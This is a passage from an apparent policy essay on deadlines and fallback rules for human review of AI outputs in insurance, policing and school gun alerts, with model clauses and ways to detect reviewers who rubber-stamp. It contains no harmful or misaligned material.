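| The output stands | The affected person | Outputs that are more dangerous to delay than to get wrong | The organisation gains by not reviewing |
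| A senior person decides | The organisation | Rare, serious cases | A second queue |
| The affected person wins | The organisation | Requests for money or treatment, with complete records | Fraud, unsafe treatment and hasty refusals |

Voiding an AI output sometimes gives the affected person what they want. If a notice to stop a rent subsidy is void, the tenant keeps the subsidy. But if an insurer's draft denial is void, the patient still has no approval for treatment, and no refusal to appeal. When someone is asking for something new, the rule has to grant or deny the request as well as void the output.

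Letting the output stand after a missed deadline is the worst choice for most decisions against individuals, because it rewards the organisation for having too few reviewers. Medicare Advantage comes close to this by treating a missed deadline as a denial, although the patient can then appeal.

If the affected person wins by default when the deadline passes, the organisation is tempted instead to refuse everything just before it. A regulator can look for that too. An insurer whose denials cluster just before the deadline, after very short reviews, probably isn't considering the claims properly.

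Sending late cases to a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has time to review them. In the example with 50 arrivals an hour, about 22 would miss the limit and go to the supervisor. They would also tend to arrive together, since they are late for the same reason. The supervisor needs a deadline too, and there has to be a fallback if the supervisor misses it.

Recital 35 and Article 26 of the AI Act require police to delete the data from a biometric search if authorisation is refused, but neither covers police who miss the 24-hour or 48-hour deadline for requesting it. National laws could treat a missed deadline as a refusal, which would make the search void and require police to delete the data.

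When reviewers run out of time, the organisation that decides how many to employ should generally bear the consequences. The exception is an output that could save someone's life, such as a gun alert, which should go to the dispatcher marked as unreviewed.

### The objection that deadlines produce hurried approval

A reviewer with ten minutes left and 40 files to go can meet the deadline by approving them all. A strict deadline may therefore produce worthless reviews in place of late ones, which protects people less even though the statistics look better.

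There is some evidence that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that reviews of AI agents also get worse when approval requests are too frequent or too rushed.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers can let drafts through unread even without laziness or automation bias. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, which is the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the effectiveness of checking and the loss from an error. A longer queue makes the reviewer's time more valuable, which raises the threshold. In one example, the threshold rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common,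 so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread even though more of them are wrong.

This is a mathematical model that nobody has checked against real reviewers. Its results may also be too optimistic about insurers, because the error cost in the formula includes only the harm an organisation takes into account, and an insurer doesn't suffer when a patient goes without treatment.

The most obvious remedy is a minimum review time, which would have stopped doctors at Cigna from signing denials in 1.2 seconds. But it also reduces capacity. If the reviewer in the queueing example had to spend two minutes on each item instead of one, capacity would fall from 60 items an hour to 30. With 50 items arriving each hour, the backlog would grow by 20 an hour, and soon every item would be late. A regulator that sets a minimum time therefore also has to require more staff or lengthen the deadline.

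In a July 2026 proposal, Ghanem says the review window must be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it can't be, the organisation shouldn't pretend that a person is approving each action. It should either not automate the action or have someone set limits in advance and let the system take only quickly reversible actions within them. Staff then audit a sample afterwards and can halt the system at any time. To check whether the window is long enough, Ghanem would compare it with the median review time and look at the length of the queue.

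The condition is sensible, but the median could mislead. In the queueing example, reviews take one minute on average and the window is five minutes, so the condition seems easy to meet, yet 43% of items are late. Whether an item is late depends on its wait plus its review time, and the slowest items matter as well as the typical one. Ghanem's queue measure would show part of this problem.

Ghanem adds six other conditions:

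- Reviewers can do the task without AI, and practise doing so.
- They see the evidence and how uncertain the system is.
- They record their own judgement before seeing the system's.
- They regularly face planted errors.
- They don't report to the team that builds or runs the system.
- Someone has tested that they can stop it in time.

The list comes from a conceptual paper about software security and is not based on an experiment. Ghanem notes that physical systems would need separate treatment because people often can't reverse what those systems do. Most of the conditions would still make sense for a control room or an insurer. The condition about judging first is the most doubtful as a general rule, because the experiments on doctors found that judging first can make decisions slightly worse when the AI is very good.

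Measuring how many errors reviewers catch is probably the best way to choose a deadline, because it shows directly whether the review works. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in three minutes, a regulator has no reason to insist on ten. If they catch only 20%, the deadline is too short, the staff need training, or people can't do the task.

Simple approval records can also help identify a reviewer who isn't checking. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 200 outputs in a row are all correct is less than 1 in 28,000, so someone who approves 200 in a row has almost certainly missed an error. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, that chance is about 13%, so 200 straight approvals are only weak evidence of a missed error.

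*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at rejection rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. The AI may be producing bad outputs, or reviewers may be overruling correct ones to look busy. The paper therefore recommends that people also read a selection of cases.

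Reducing the number of reviews may help more than any of these. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample within limits set in advance will catch more errors than having someone approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly, though it fits the steep decline among testers who approved long series of commands. Auditing comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, so people would still have to approve a bank transfer or an email to a customer beforehand.

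### Two model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, not the text of any law. The first is for AI-drafted police reports.

1. An officer who uses AI to draft a report must record their own account of the incident before opening the draft.
2. The officer must compare the draft with that account, and with the parts of the recording that support any arrest, search, use of force or charge.
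3. The officer must finish before any of the AI-written text goes to a court or prosecutor, and within 24 hours after the software produces the draft.
4. The officer must sign a statement that names the program, lists what they compared and gives the time they finished.
5. If the officer misses the limit, the draft is void and the officer must write the report without it.
6. The agency must keep the account and the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.

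The 24-hour deadline is an outer limit, and an arrest will usually require an earlier check. The fifth line is strict because an officer who loses the draft also loses any time it saved, which gives officers a reason to check promptly. A department might still allow an extension for an officer who falls ill. According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, California already requires each agency to have a policy on AI-written reports, so a department there could add these lines to its policy without waiting for the legislature.

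The second clause is for gun alerts from school cameras. It starts from the four rules in "Weapon alerts and review before police are sent", which cover confirmation, the two-minute limit, unreviewed alerts and the dispatcher's check, and adds three more:

1. The software may send an alert only to designated reviewers, and at least two must be on duty whenever it is running.
2. If a reviewer cancels an alert after officers have set out, the dispatcher must tell them at once.
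3. Every month, the operator must test the reviewers with images of guns and harmless objects, and report how many of each they get right.

The clause's safeguards overlap on purpose. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner after the Kenwood incident that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". If someone forwards a screenshot despite the first line, the dispatcher's check can still stop the police from setting out.

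A two-minute deadline may be too short. If reviews averaged one minute and varied as much as the queueing formula assumes, about 14% would take longer than two minutes even with no queue. A district should time its own reviewers before it sets the deadline.

Keeping two reviewers on duty day and night would require at least nine full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If a district the size of Baltimore County received 5,000 alerts in two years, the reviewers would have about seven a day to review. Twenty such districts could share one control room, and its reviewers would still get only about six alerts an hour.
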